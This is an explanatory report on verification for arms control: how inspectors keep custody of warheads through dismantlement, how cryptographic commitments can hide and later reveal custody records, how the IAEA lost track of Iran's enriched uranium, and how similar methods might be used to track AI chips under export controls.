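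FT-34 shows why a host insists on shrouds. Staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1967), which owned the American plants, reported that even modest access let inspectors learn sensitive design information from tools, fixtures and shipping containers. One team also picked up a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that had supposedly been cleaned, and analysis of it revealed classified information. The staff proposed a single building, used only for monitored dismantlement, that would not contain such revealing items. Such a building would also be easier to sweep because less equipment would need to be covered.

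Better instruments can speed up the sweep. In the 2019 exercise, a member of the host team had to move a handheld detector over the walls and floor while an inspector gave instructions. In 2022 the teams used a camera that images gamma radiation. It covers places that are hard to reach by hand and reduces the chance of human error. Inspectors could check the camera by asking for a test image of a known radioactive source in a sealed holder.

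Even so, the exercise Universität Hamburg describes had little time to spare. Checking the existing seals, adding new ones and testing the portal monitor and surveillance cameras took up most of the third day. The sweeps, the dismantlement and the sealing of the containers all took place on the fourth. The organisers assumed that the monitor, the cameras and some of the seals were still in place from an earlier inspection, because installing them would have taken too long. The timetable therefore understates the work involved in a first inspection.

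### Following the parts

FT-34 followed separated parts further than any other rehearsal. Inspectors checked the weapons at Pantex but did not see the technicians take them apart. The plutonium then went to Rocky Flats in Colorado, the uranium to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and most of the non-nuclear parts to Paducah in Kentucky. Inspectors watched staff burn the explosive.

Much of the accounting depended on weight. Plant staff weighed the weapons before disassembly and the parts afterwards, while the inspectors made spot checks and compared the totals. The totals for one batch differed by as much as 3 per cent. In a 10-tonne batch, that would be 300 kilograms, many times the weight of a pit. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency blamed inaccurate scales, differences in record-keeping among the four plants and mistakes by inspectors. It recommended weighing the nuclear material separately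 on sensitive scales.

The organisers had also planted fake weapons. Each of the four identical batches contained ten real weapons and eight fakes. At the lowest level of access, inspectors could only look at the outside of the weapons and take measurements such as size and weight, and they identified 49 per cent correctly. They would have been right 56 per cent of the time if they had called every weapon real. At the highest level, which included X-rays, they identified 81 per cent correctly. The fakes also contained nuclear material, so the plants processed it with material from the real weapons and included it in the total that the host was supposedly giving up.

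Inspectors did even worse in the assay laboratories, where they checked the purity and isotopic composition of the recovered plutonium and uranium. The organisers arranged for the host to cheat in 187 of the 504 operations, and the inspectors correctly reported cheating in seven of these cases, or about 4 per cent. Most of those detections came from faulty equipment or mistakes by laboratory staff.

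In another exercise at Oak Ridge, the inspectors kept the uranium samples under their own control, but the host controlled the laboratory. The instrument there analyses a sample by heating a filament coated with it. The host secretly heated a different filament by remote control, so the instrument measured the wrong material even though the inspectors' sample was inside it. Even a team of three professional scientists from the plant's contractor noticed none of the cheating.

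This test showed that custody of a part or sample is of little use if the host can choose what the detector measures. That remains true nearly sixty years later, although modern instruments may be harder to manipulate in the same way. The agency concluded that inspectors need complete control of the laboratory. A host is unlikely to agree to that for parts with a secret shape or composition, so inspectors would have to rely on jointly approved equipment behind an information barrier.

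### The container that left unsealed

The plan for the 2022 exercise at Jülich did not include a break in the chain of custody. The site had a dismantlement room, a measurement room and an equipment room, and five cameras monitored these rooms and each other. On the fourth day, the inspectors swept the dismantlement room, and a radiation template confirmed the identity of the mock warhead. The host then carried out the notional dismantlement.

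The procedure called for sealing every container immediately, starting with the one that held the nuclear material, before moving any of them. The teams instead agreed to seal and remove the other containers first. The empty warhead container and the container of other components both passed the portal monitor without an alarm. An inspector watched the entrance to the dismantlement room throughout.

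The container with the nuclear material was due to get an electronic fibre seal. The host team wrongly believed applying the seal required the camera terminal in the equipment room and proposed doing the work there. The inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader. The container therefore moved, still unsealed, into a room that nobody had checked for hidden material or ways of smuggling material out.

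Several other things then went wrong. One of the two cameras in the room stopped working for a few minutes. The terminal for the electronic seal also failed, and the host brought in a spare that nobody had declared authenticated. At times only one inspector was with the container, among several hosts. One of the hosts leaned over it, and the inspectors could not rule out that something had been removed or added. No one had swept the cart under the container either.

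The host team insisted that an inspector had stood next to the container throughout and that no material could have gone missing. The inspectors would not rely on the word of colleagues who might have been distracted, bribed or coerced, and the recording could not settle the matter. They reported that they could not confirm that the dismantlement had taken place without diversion.

Later measurements could not close the gap. After the container was sealed, the teams made a new radiation template of its contents, but they had no earlier template of the separated material to compare it with. The final sweeps could show whether material remained in the rooms the inspectors checked, but not whether someone had already carried it away.

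As far as the published account shows, the host had not diverted anything, so the inspectors' decision to withhold approval was similar to a false reject, but of a whole dismantlement instead of a single seal. They had good reasons for it, since a host that wanted to steal material could have staged the same series of mishaps.

The conditions were partly to blame, and a well-drilled team might have avoided the episode. The pandemic had kept the teams from meeting in person beforehand, and several participants were new to verification. The evaluators found that many people did not know the full procedure and relied on a short checklist. They also thought inspectors should never have had to work alone and more cameras would have helped.

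The apparent success in Norway also calls for caution, because it showed that the inspectors could carry out the procedures but did not test whether those procedures would have caught a cheat. The inspectors reported that they had been able to use every technique they considered necessary to keep the chain unbroken. But afterwards the teams identified several points at which the host might have diverted material or deceived the inspectors. The cameras were only notional, and nobody authenticated the equipment the host supplied. The inspectors also sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, which would be most unlikely in a real weapons plant.

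Universität Hamburg concluded that teams should prepare most thoroughly for the movement of the warhead and nuclear-material containers and the sealing of the nuclear material. Inspectors can often repeat a sweep that goes badly, but they can't go back and watch a container that has already travelled unsealed. A practical rule would be to bring the seal, its reader and a tested spare into the dismantlement room before the work starts, and to move nothing until two inspectors have checked the seal.

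## Keeping custody records without revealing secrets

A chain of custody needs a register as well as seals. Inspectors need it to know which tag belongs on which container, when somebody last changed a seal, and where the container was before. When one warhead goes into the dismantlement cell and three containers come out, only a written record connects the new seals with the old one.

The host already keeps its own custody records. *Everything Counts* (Pomper, Alberque and colleagues, 2022), a study from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), describes the paper "passport" that used to travel with each Russian warhead from the factory until its final return there. Staff used it to record every component, transfer and other action that affected the warhead. A computer system developed jointly with the United States later replaced the passport. The American armed forces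 use a similar system.

### Why the host won't hand over the list

Warhead movements are among the most sensitive entries in such a register. The United States helped Russia protect its warheads between 1995 and 2013 and supported more than 500 shipments. Pomper and colleagues report that Russia gave the Americans the date and distance of each shipment, but only 30 days afterwards. Both governments agreed never to share current or future shipment plans.

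A list of warhead locations could also serve as a target list. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons* (2005) judges this danger small for the United States and Russia, whose submarines at sea would survive an attack, but predicts that both governments would still consider an itemised list too sensitive to exchange in the near future. The danger is greater for a country with a few dozen warheads and no such submarines.

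In the committee's view, governments will exchange detailed lists only once they trust each other, but they need such exchanges to build trust. While they wait, they lose the chance to record which warheads they assemble and dismantle. The committee therefore proposed that the host hand over the complete list at the start, in a form the inspector can't read, and reveal parts of it later.

### Sealing a record with a digest

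This technique is called a cryptographic commitment. It uses a hash function, a public calculation that turns text of any length into a short string of characters called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the digest to the text or find two texts with the same digest.

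Suppose the host's record reads "3 March, warhead 417, site 12". The host calculates the record's digest and sends only that to the inspector. In September the inspector asks to see the record. The host sends the text, and she calculates its digest herself. If it matches the one she stored in March, the host hasn't changed the record since then. If the host had replaced "site 12" with "site 30", the digests would differ.

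An inspector may be able to defeat this simple version by trying every possible record. If there are 50 possible sites and she knows the date and the warhead's number, she can calculate the digests of all 50 possible records and see which one matches. An ordinary computer does this in well under a second. Even if the warhead could be any of 5,000, she would need at most 250,000 tries.

The host therefore adds a long random value to the record before calculating the digest, and keeps the value secret until it opens the record. If the value has 128 binary digits, the inspector has to try every possible value with every site:

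*50 × 2¹²⁸ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ combinations*

At a trillion tries a second, this would take about 5 × 10²⁰ years.

### A passport for each warhead

Pomper and colleagues proposed that the United States and Russia exchange digests of their warheads' passports. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a working prototype. Every time staff move, repair or check a warhead, the host adds an entry to its passport. The entry has 11 fields: the time, the location, the warhead's status, the identities of its second stage and of two parts that need regular replacement, the operation, the people responsible, whether an exception applies, the reason for it, and the digest of the previous entry.

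In this invented extract, the digests are shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Date | Location | Operation | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Site 12 | Inventory | 70E1 | 3B9A |
| 2 | 9 May | Site 12 | Handover to road crew | 3B9A | 51C8 |
| 3 | 10 May | Dismantlement plant | Arrival | 51C8 | E92F |

The inspector receives only the last column, mixed in with digests for other warheads. If the host later changed the site in entry 1, that entry's digest would no longer match the inspector's copy or the link in entry 2. The links also prevent the host from passing off an entry for one warhead as part of another's history.

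An inspector may be entitled to see a location but not the names of the staff. The host therefore calculates a separate digest for each field, joins the digests in pairs, calculates a digest of each pair, and continues until only one is left. The host sends the inspector only this top digest. If there are four fields, A to D, the host can later reveal A by supplying A and its random value, the digest of B, and the combined digest of C and D. The inspector can then recalculate the top digest without learning B, C or D.

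Each field needs its own random value because some fields have so few possible contents that they could be guessed. Perry lists about 50 Russian locations, and the exception field can only be yes or no. The software derives all the random values from one secret key. Anyone who stole the key could recreate them and guess the contents, most easily in entries the host had already partly opened.

Each digest comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the inspector check that the hidden entry follows agreed rules without seeing the entry. For example, recorded times must move forward, an American transfer of custody must involve two different people, and a journey must take a plausible amount of time. The two sides must generate the system's starting parameters together, because anyone who kept the secret numbers used to create them could forge proofs.

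In Perry's example, a Russian rail journey should take 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. The host can't prove that it followed the rule, so it marks the entry as an exception and reveals the reason. The other side accepts the explanation or takes it to a joint commission.

The proof covers only an entry and the one before it. As described, it would not reveal that the host had continued the same entry in two different ways, one in which technicians dismantle the warhead and one in which it returns to storage. Inspectors would discover this only if they opened both.

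### What a challenge reveals

At agreed intervals, each side picks some of the other's digests and asks to see certain fields. In another of Perry's examples, Russia asks for the location and operation in one American entry and learns that it records maintenance at Pantex. The United States also reveals the link to the previous entry. Without opening that previous entry, Russia can work out from the rules that the warhead was already inactive and at Pantex when it was made. A host would have to allow for such deductions when negotiating how many challenges to permit.

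The timing of entries can also reveal information, because the host must send each digest as soon as the event occurs. A sudden burst of entries might show that the host was moving many warheads in a crisis.

Perry tested the software on 92 invented Russian cases and 59 American ones. Preparing the proof for one entry took about 37 minutes on a rented cloud computer, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. Handling 10,000 entries a day would require about 260 such computers running continuously. A government could afford this, but the computers would have to be secure enough for secret data. Thirty years of digests and answers would take about 22 gigabytes. The tests show that the system is fast enough, but they didn't include an attack by outsiders.

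Because each country suspects that the other's hash functions have hidden weaknesses, the system uses one from each and puts the two digests side by side. A weakness in one function then doesn't let a forger rewrite a record, because the forger would need a second text that matched both digests. Perry claims that such a weakness doesn't affect overall security, but it could still affect secrecy. If one function leaked part of the text, the second digest would not undo the leak.

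The passport would also need changes before inspectors could use it to follow a warhead through dismantlement. It has no field for a tag or seal number, so an inspector cannot directly match a container to its passport. Its history also ends when the warhead is dismantled, which is when the register has to start tracking several containers. Negotiators could add tag numbers and the pit's serial number, which Pomper and colleagues suggest might support a treaty limiting pits.

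### One digest for a whole country

An earlier proposal, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019), starts with sites instead of warheads and was written with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites and weapons, but North Korea feared that the list would guide an attack if talks failed. Under this scheme, North Korea would commit to the entire list with one digest, short enough to write on a piece of paper, and reveal the list site by site as negotiations progressed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had already explored the idea for warhead stockpiles.

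The escrow covers North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart. Every point has its own entry in the declaration, even if nothing is there. If the United States suspects a particular location, it can name the coordinates and ask North Korea to prove whether the declaration includes a site there. A declared site can be left for a later inspection, but if the declaration lists nothing there, inspectors need to visit. Each answer reveals whether a location contains a declared site, so the host would probably insist on limiting the number of questions. The passport system has no equivalent test because its records track warheads rather than places.

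The host can also open each site's record in stages, for instance revealing the type of site first and the number of warheads just before an inspection. Each record includes random numbers from both the host and the inspectors. Including the inspectors' number proves that the host made the commitment after receiving it.

The escrow records only a single moment, so Philippe and colleagues combine it with a freeze in which the host agrees not to move items between sites and satellites monitor for movement. This combination could suit warheads waiting in storage, while passports are better for warheads that move often. The host could also repeat the escrow periodically and link each version to the previous one.

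Either scheme has to remain secure for as long as the digests matter. In 2005 the National Academies committee recommended a hash function called SHA-1, in which specialists had reported no flaw. Philippe and colleagues note that researchers have since produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 digest. A host that could do this with warhead records could send one digest and decide later which of two records to reveal. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions and making new commitments if doubts arise about the old ones.

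### An unaltered record can be false

A commitment shows that the host hasn't changed a record since sending the digest, but not that the record was true when the host wrote it. If the host enters "site 12" while the warhead is at site 30, the false record will still match its digest, and the zero-knowledge proof will confirm only that the entry follows the rules.

Perry argues that both governments have good reason to keep accurate databases, because errors could lead to the loss or theft of a warhead and foreign intelligence might expose a fake second database. This is persuasive for the database that the host itself uses, but less so for the data it commits to. A host that wanted to hide 20 warheads could leave them out of that data without having to invent a history for them. CNS's *Nuclear Verification’s Holy Grail* (2024), by the team behind the passport idea, acknowledges that the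 team's earlier study dealt with only one element of warhead verification.

Commitments make lying riskier. The host has to decide what its records say before it knows which ones the inspectors will open or what evidence they will have by then. A false record of where a warhead was in March could conflict with a satellite picture that the inspectors don't study until years later.

### Comparing records with warheads

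The most direct check is to visit a site and compare the records with what is there. In the procedure that the National Academies committee outlines, inspectors choose a storage site and all warhead movements there stop. The inspectors pick a bunker, the host reveals the records for it, and the inspectors check these against the digests they already hold. They then go in and read the tags. The host must have sent the digests before it learned of the visit, or it could write the records to match what was in the bunker.

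Inspectors need to compare records and warheads in both directions. If they pick a digest at random, open it and ask to see the warhead with that tag, they can catch a record with no matching warhead. If they read the tag on each warhead in the bunker and ask for its record, they can catch a warhead that the host left out of its records. Only this second check could expose the 20 hidden warheads, and only if some of them are at a site inspectors visit.

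A random process that neither side controls can choose the site. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) proposes using public random number generators to select the missile silos that a state must show to be empty under satellite observation. The same method could select storage bunkers, provided that the host can't move warheads once it knows the result.

Surprise visits can also test entries that the host committed to before it knew anyone would check. Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced and read warhead 417's tag at site 12. If the last entry that the host committed to before the visit puts the warhead at site 30, the host has to explain the contradiction.

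A matching tag and record don't show what is inside the container. The National Academies committee thought this mattered little in an ordinary stockpile count, because a host has little to gain by presenting a dummy as a warhead. It made an exception for warheads awaiting dismantlement, where inspectors still need to confirm that each item is a warhead and that its seals are intact.

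## Responding to a broken seal or a gap in the record

Inspectors who check hundreds of containers over several years will almost certainly find a damaged seal, a dead camera or a container that arrived late. Most of these anomalies will have innocent causes. Gerdes and colleagues expected any successful treaty to need robust procedures for settling doubts about the number and location of items. The two governments should agree on these procedures before monitoring begins, because after a seal breaks, each side will know which rules favor it.

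### From the alarm to a decision

If inspectors find a cracked seal on a container in a storage bunker, they first secure the container. The host cancels any planned move, an inspector stays beside the container, and the team adds a new seal without removing the old one. The new seal limits the doubt to the time before they arrived. The old seal may carry the only traces of an intrusion, so they photograph it in place before anyone cuts it off for the laboratory. They also copy any recordings before the host's staff repair the equipment.

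The type of failure determines how many containers are in doubt and for what period. A cracked seal puts one container in doubt for the whole period since the last inspection. A camera failure may last only 20 minutes, but it casts doubt on every container in view, so inspectors have to check all the seals in the room. If a forklift carrying a container arrives late, they have to consider whether anyone could have defeated that container's seal during the short trip.

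Other records may explain a broken seal or a gap. If a second seal on the same lid is intact and the camera recorded a trolley hitting the container, the collision probably cracked the broken seal. If the Los Alamos storage system signals a significant number of unauthorised events, the parties open the bunker early, and the inspectors may review the saved recordings together with the host's staff.

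Inspectors should then ask the host for its explanation before they reveal what they have found, so that the host can't fit its story to the evidence. A register entry about the collision that the host committed to on the day it happened supports the explanation better than a statement written after the inspectors complained.

Gerdes and colleagues wanted the treaty to make the host demonstrate its compliance, instead of leaving inspectors to uncover violations. They argued that plant staff who see inspectors as hostile auditors may start to see fooling them as winning. If the staff's job is to convince inspectors that the host is complying, they have a reason to help explain a broken seal.

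When inspectors find a broken seal or a gap in the record, they have to accept the item, measure it again or exclude it. If the evidence explains the break or gap, they can accept the item, fit new seals and record the reason.

If it doesn't, inspectors can repeat warhead confirmation and scan the container's walls. If the warhead passes, they have a new baseline, and the chain of custody starts again from that day. For a treaty that counts dismantled warheads, it usually doesn't matter whether this is the same warhead, because exchanging one genuine warhead for another leaves the total unchanged. But inspectors have to make the measurement before dismantlement. At Jülich, they had no earlier template of the separated material, so measuring it afterwards couldn't close the gap.

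If they can't measure the item again, or the result is still doubtful, they can exclude it from the count.

### What one alarm is worth

Even a good seal produces mostly false alarms when intrusions are rare. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sealed containers, and someone has opened one of them. In this invented example, a check detects a real intrusion 90 per cent of the time and gives a false reject for 1 per cent of untouched seals:

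*real alarms = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9*

*false alarms = 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10*

*chance that an alarm is real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.99) ≈ 0.08*

The inspectors can expect about 11 alarms, each with roughly an 8 per cent chance of indicating a real intrusion. The check correctly clears about 99 per cent of the untouched containers, but there are so many of them that the false alarms outnumber the single intrusion.

The number of alarms does little to show whether the host opened a container. An honest host would also produce about ten, and chance could easily make that six or fourteen. Clearing every alarm wouldn't prove that all the containers were untouched, because the check has a one-in-ten chance of missing an opened one.

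The 8 per cent figure holds only if someone opened exactly one container. If the host had opened ten, inspectors would expect about 19 alarms, and nearly half would be real. If it had opened none, all the alarms would be false. Inspectors can't look up the true figure, because it depends on what the host has decided to do. Two inspectors who trust the host to different degrees can therefore reasonably disagree about the same cracked seal.

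An 8 per cent chance is too low to justify an accusation. Johnston and Garcia say that in most uses of seals a false reject is about as undesirable as a false accept, because wrongly claiming that someone attacked a seal can have serious repercussions. But 8 per cent is about 80 times the chance for a container picked at random, so the inspectors have good reason to investigate.

### What a second sensor adds

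Now suppose a motion sensor also monitors each container, with the same error rates as the seal check and no causes of error in common. The 1,000 containers would divide as follows:

| Result | Expected number of containers | Chance that someone opened a given container |
|---|---|---|
| Seal and motion sensor both give an alarm | 0.9 | 89 per cent |
| Only the seal gives an alarm | 10 | 0.9 per cent |
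| Only the motion sensor gives an alarm | 10 | 0.9 per cent |
| Neither gives an alarm | 979 | 0.001 per cent |

An untouched container gives a double alarm only if both devices make a mistake, which should happen to about 0.1 of the 999 untouched containers:

*0.9 × 0.9 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 999 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.89*

The chance that the seal's alarm is real rises from 8 to 89 per cent if the second sensor also raises an alarm, and falls to under 1 per cent if it doesn't.

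Inspectors still have to decide how to handle single alarms. If they ignored these, they would detect the intrusion 81 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the seal alone. If they treated every alarm as serious, they would detect it 99 per cent of the time but have to resolve about 21 alarms, of which fewer than one in twenty would be real. A reasonable compromise is to remeasure the container after a double alarm and start with a cheaper examination after a single one.

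The 89 per cent figure is optimistic because real devices often share causes of error. A forklift bumping a container may crack its seal and set off the motion sensor. If one in ten of the seal's false rejects coincided with a false alarm from the sensor, only about 45 per cent of double alarms would be real. Johnston and Garcia call the interactions between layers of security extraordinarily difficult to analyse, so inspectors should test the two devices together instead of multiplying their error rates.

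### When a treaty can tolerate doubt

Losing track of one nuclear weapon, even temporarily, is a catastrophe for a country's own security, but Gerdes and colleagues thought a treaty could be less strict about a few of the weapons awaiting dismantlement. They proposed letting inspectors occasionally veto a particular warhead's dismantlement, without suspending the treaty, if they were unhappy with how it was going or lost a signal from the monitoring equipment. The host could also withdraw a warhead that was causing it problems.

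If both sides agreed, the warhead would go back to the beginning of the procedure. Otherwise the host would get no credit for dismantling it.

If a treaty requires a host to dismantle 3,000 warheads and the inspectors veto 30 of those it presents, the host gets credit for 2,970 and has to present 30 others. Nobody has to prove that it cheated. If it did divert one of the 30, it gained nothing in the count, because that warhead still counts as existing under the treaty. An honest host is slightly worse off, especially if its technicians have already taken the doubtful warheads apart, since it then has to give up 30 more than it promised.

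The credit rule makes false rejects easier to tolerate. Johnston and Garcia accept a high rate of them when suspicious items are cheap to discard or a later examination can reliably settle the question. Warheads are expensive, but the rule lets the parties remove a suspect one from the treaty's accounts.

But the penalty may be too small to stop a host from experimenting. Johnston and Garcia describe attackers who learn about a security system by studying how it responds to unusual conditions. A host could attack one seal, lose credit for one warhead and learn how the inspectors react. Inspectors therefore need to look for patterns among the doubtful warheads, and a treaty might require the two governments to discuss the matter once the host has lost credit for a set number. The rule also does not address undetected attacks.

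Gerdes and colleagues acknowledged that such flexibility might not be appropriate once arsenals were much smaller. Five doubtful warheads are 0.25 per cent of an arsenal of 2,000 but 25 per cent of an arsenal of 20. If the agreement requires a country to give up all its warheads, one doubtful warhead could be its entire remaining arsenal. Withholding credit for that warhead wouldn't help either, because the host would have no other to present.

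Small numbers do make an alarm more informative. If someone has opened one of 20 containers, the seal from the earlier example gives on average 0.9 real alarms and 0.19 false ones, so an alarm has about an 83 per cent chance of being real. But false alarms don't disappear. Checking 20 containers four times each gives 80 checks, and the chance of at least one false reject, if nobody has touched any of the containers, is:

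*1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55*

Under a treaty that allowed no doubtful warheads, inspectors would therefore probably face at least one false alarm that they couldn't dismiss. They would need a reliable way to remeasure any warhead, and the host would have to agree in advance to let them use it.

### The IAEA's lost record in Iran

The best-documented loss of continuity of knowledge concerns civilian nuclear material in Iran, which has promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under a 2015 agreement with foreign powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted additional IAEA monitoring, which it has since ended in stages.

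Since February 2021, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency still had monitoring equipment in Iran but couldn't get to it. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warning that the agency's confidence in its continuity of knowledge was declining. In June 2022 Iran decided to remove all the surveillance equipment connected with the 2015 agreement. The IAEA (2025) reports that it has lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, two of their main parts (rotors and bellows), heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it will not be possible to restore this knowledge.

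The inspection of enriched uranium continued until Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The IAEA stopped its verification work that day, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), from 4 June, gives this estimate of what Iran had when the attacks began:

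| Enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 | Kilograms of uranium |
|---|---|
| Hexafluoride, enriched up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 20 per cent | 184.1 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 60 per cent | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

Uranium hexafluoride is the compound that enrichment plants process. Material enriched to 60 per cent causes the most concern because it needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. The baseline of 440.9 kilograms was partly an estimate. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the figure for the remaining 8 was based on Iran's information and the plants' past operating records.

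Some inspections resumed after Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025. Inspectors visited undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. On 20 November, Iran declared the agreement terminated. The agency stopped work again when the United States and Israel launched further attacks on 28 February 2026, and its only inspection between then and the June report was at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

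The latest report, of 13 November 2026, describes little progress. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency still couldn't verify the location of the 440.9 kilograms or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The second figure is the sum of the three lower hexafluoride categories in the table. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, which is different from finding that it had.

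The delay far exceeds the agency's standard. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect within one month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a possible bomb. It told Iran in July 2025 that verification was already overdue, and by November 2026 the gap had lasted 17 months.

### What a new baseline would require

The agency can't recover the missing months, but it can try to establish what Iran has now. It wants a special report from Iran on its enriched uranium and updated design information for the damaged plants. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press story, explains that Iran must provide such a report, giving the location and status of its nuclear material, after events such as attacks or earthquakes. Inspectors then need access to check the buildings against the design information and the uranium against the report. Some of the material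 may be under rubble, and any difference from the June 2025 figures would need an explanation.

Inspectors never established a baseline for one enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant in 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the attacks began. The Times of Israel reports in *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* that the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

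Satellite images can partly substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. Like a single alarm from a motion sensor, the traffic was a reason to look inside, but Iran didn't grant the access that the agency requested.

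If Iran opened its sites, inspectors could weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment again. They could also count the centrifuges Iran presented, but they wouldn't know how many it had built since inspectors lost access to its workshops, so a count that looked complete could miss a hidden stock. A new baseline works best for something inspectors can measure and compare with an earlier total, and much less well when they have also lost the production record.

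The obstacle to inspectors returning is now political. The European Union's diplomatic service said in September 2026 that no technical reason prevented their return. Iran argues that continuing American threats make normal inspections impossible, while the IAEA says that Iran can't suspend its obligations under any circumstances. The agency's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council in September. Grossi has since suggested gradual steps. He told the Security Council that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help with practical problems at the damaged plants, according to a Persian text of the November report on the Iranian news site Tabnak.

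The same text describes another possible way to close the gap. In a memorandum of 17 June 2026, the American and Iranian presidents agreed that a final deal would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, for instance by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. That would probably have given inspectors a chance to measure it, but Donald Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

### Where the comparison with warheads ends

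Uranium in a cylinder has no secret shape, so inspectors can weigh it and take samples without an information barrier. In that respect, they could establish a new baseline more easily in Iran than in a warhead store. But Iran can divide the uranium, mix it or enrich it further, and the material might return in different containers and at a different enrichment. A warhead awaiting dismantlement remains one object, which inspectors can tag and follow.

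The agreements also differ in how much doubt they can tolerate. A large nuclear power may keep many warheads after a treaty takes effect, so a few doubtful ones change little. Iran is not allowed any, and Grossi has said its most highly enriched uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA can't simply deny Iran credit for 440.9 kilograms, because it must account for all the declared material.

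The procedures for a cracked seal also assume that the two sides are still cooperating. In Iran, war damaged the sites and the state then refused access to most of them, so the agency lost its knowledge of a whole stockpile at once. Warhead inspections can stop in a similar way, as those under New START did in 2020. Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes, and a country with a small arsenal could fear the same for its bunkers. If it shut the inspectors out, every warhead in storage would be in doubt, and a rule for setting aside a few of them would not help.

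## Tracking AI chips after they have been registered

Developers train the largest AI models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. A single training run can use thousands of them. Few countries can make the most advanced chips, and a chip, unlike software, can be in only one place at a time. Some researchers therefore want governments to track AI chips much as inspectors would track warheads.

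For now, tracking registered chips would mainly help enforce American export controls. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China, but the US government often can't tell whether a buyer in a third country has sent its chips on to China. Later, tracking might support an international agreement that limits training. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that developers stop training a model once its ability to attack computer systems reaches a set level. Governments could enforce such a rule only if they knew where the large groups of chips were.

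Baker looked for lessons in three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on arsenals, and bans on testing. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems had repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites. For chips, Baker distinguished between getting them to undeclared locations, operating them there, and tampering with them at known locations. Baker concluded that verification could be about as manageable as it is for nuclear agreements, but that this would require ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and an early, incomplete system that governments could later extend.

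The 2023 study concentrated on mechanisms built into the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) treated these mechanisms as only one of six layers of verification, because relying on a chip's own security features still involved unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) asked what the United States could do within about a year. They see export controls as a way to test methods that a later agreement might need.

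Most parts of a warhead's chain of custody have an equivalent for chips, but only some of them are in use:

| Warhead custody | Equivalent for chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | Serial number, secret key built into the chip | In use |
| Custody register | Registry of chips and their owners | Proposed, though some data centres must report their stock |
| Tamper-indicating enclosure | Housing that shows or reacts to entry | Proposed |
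| Monitoring between visits | Location check by signal delay | Nvidia software in use, wider schemes proposed |
| Inspection | Site visits, return of randomly chosen chips | Visits in use, returns proposed |

### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

The most detailed public account of chip smuggling comes from an indictment that American prosecutors unsealed in March 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The release does not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identifies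 it as Supermicro.

The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the accused allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Some were on display for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and again for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before the second visit, prosecutors say, one of the men and a broker used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and other labels, then attached them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them moving the labels, which in warhead custody would be called lifting the tags.

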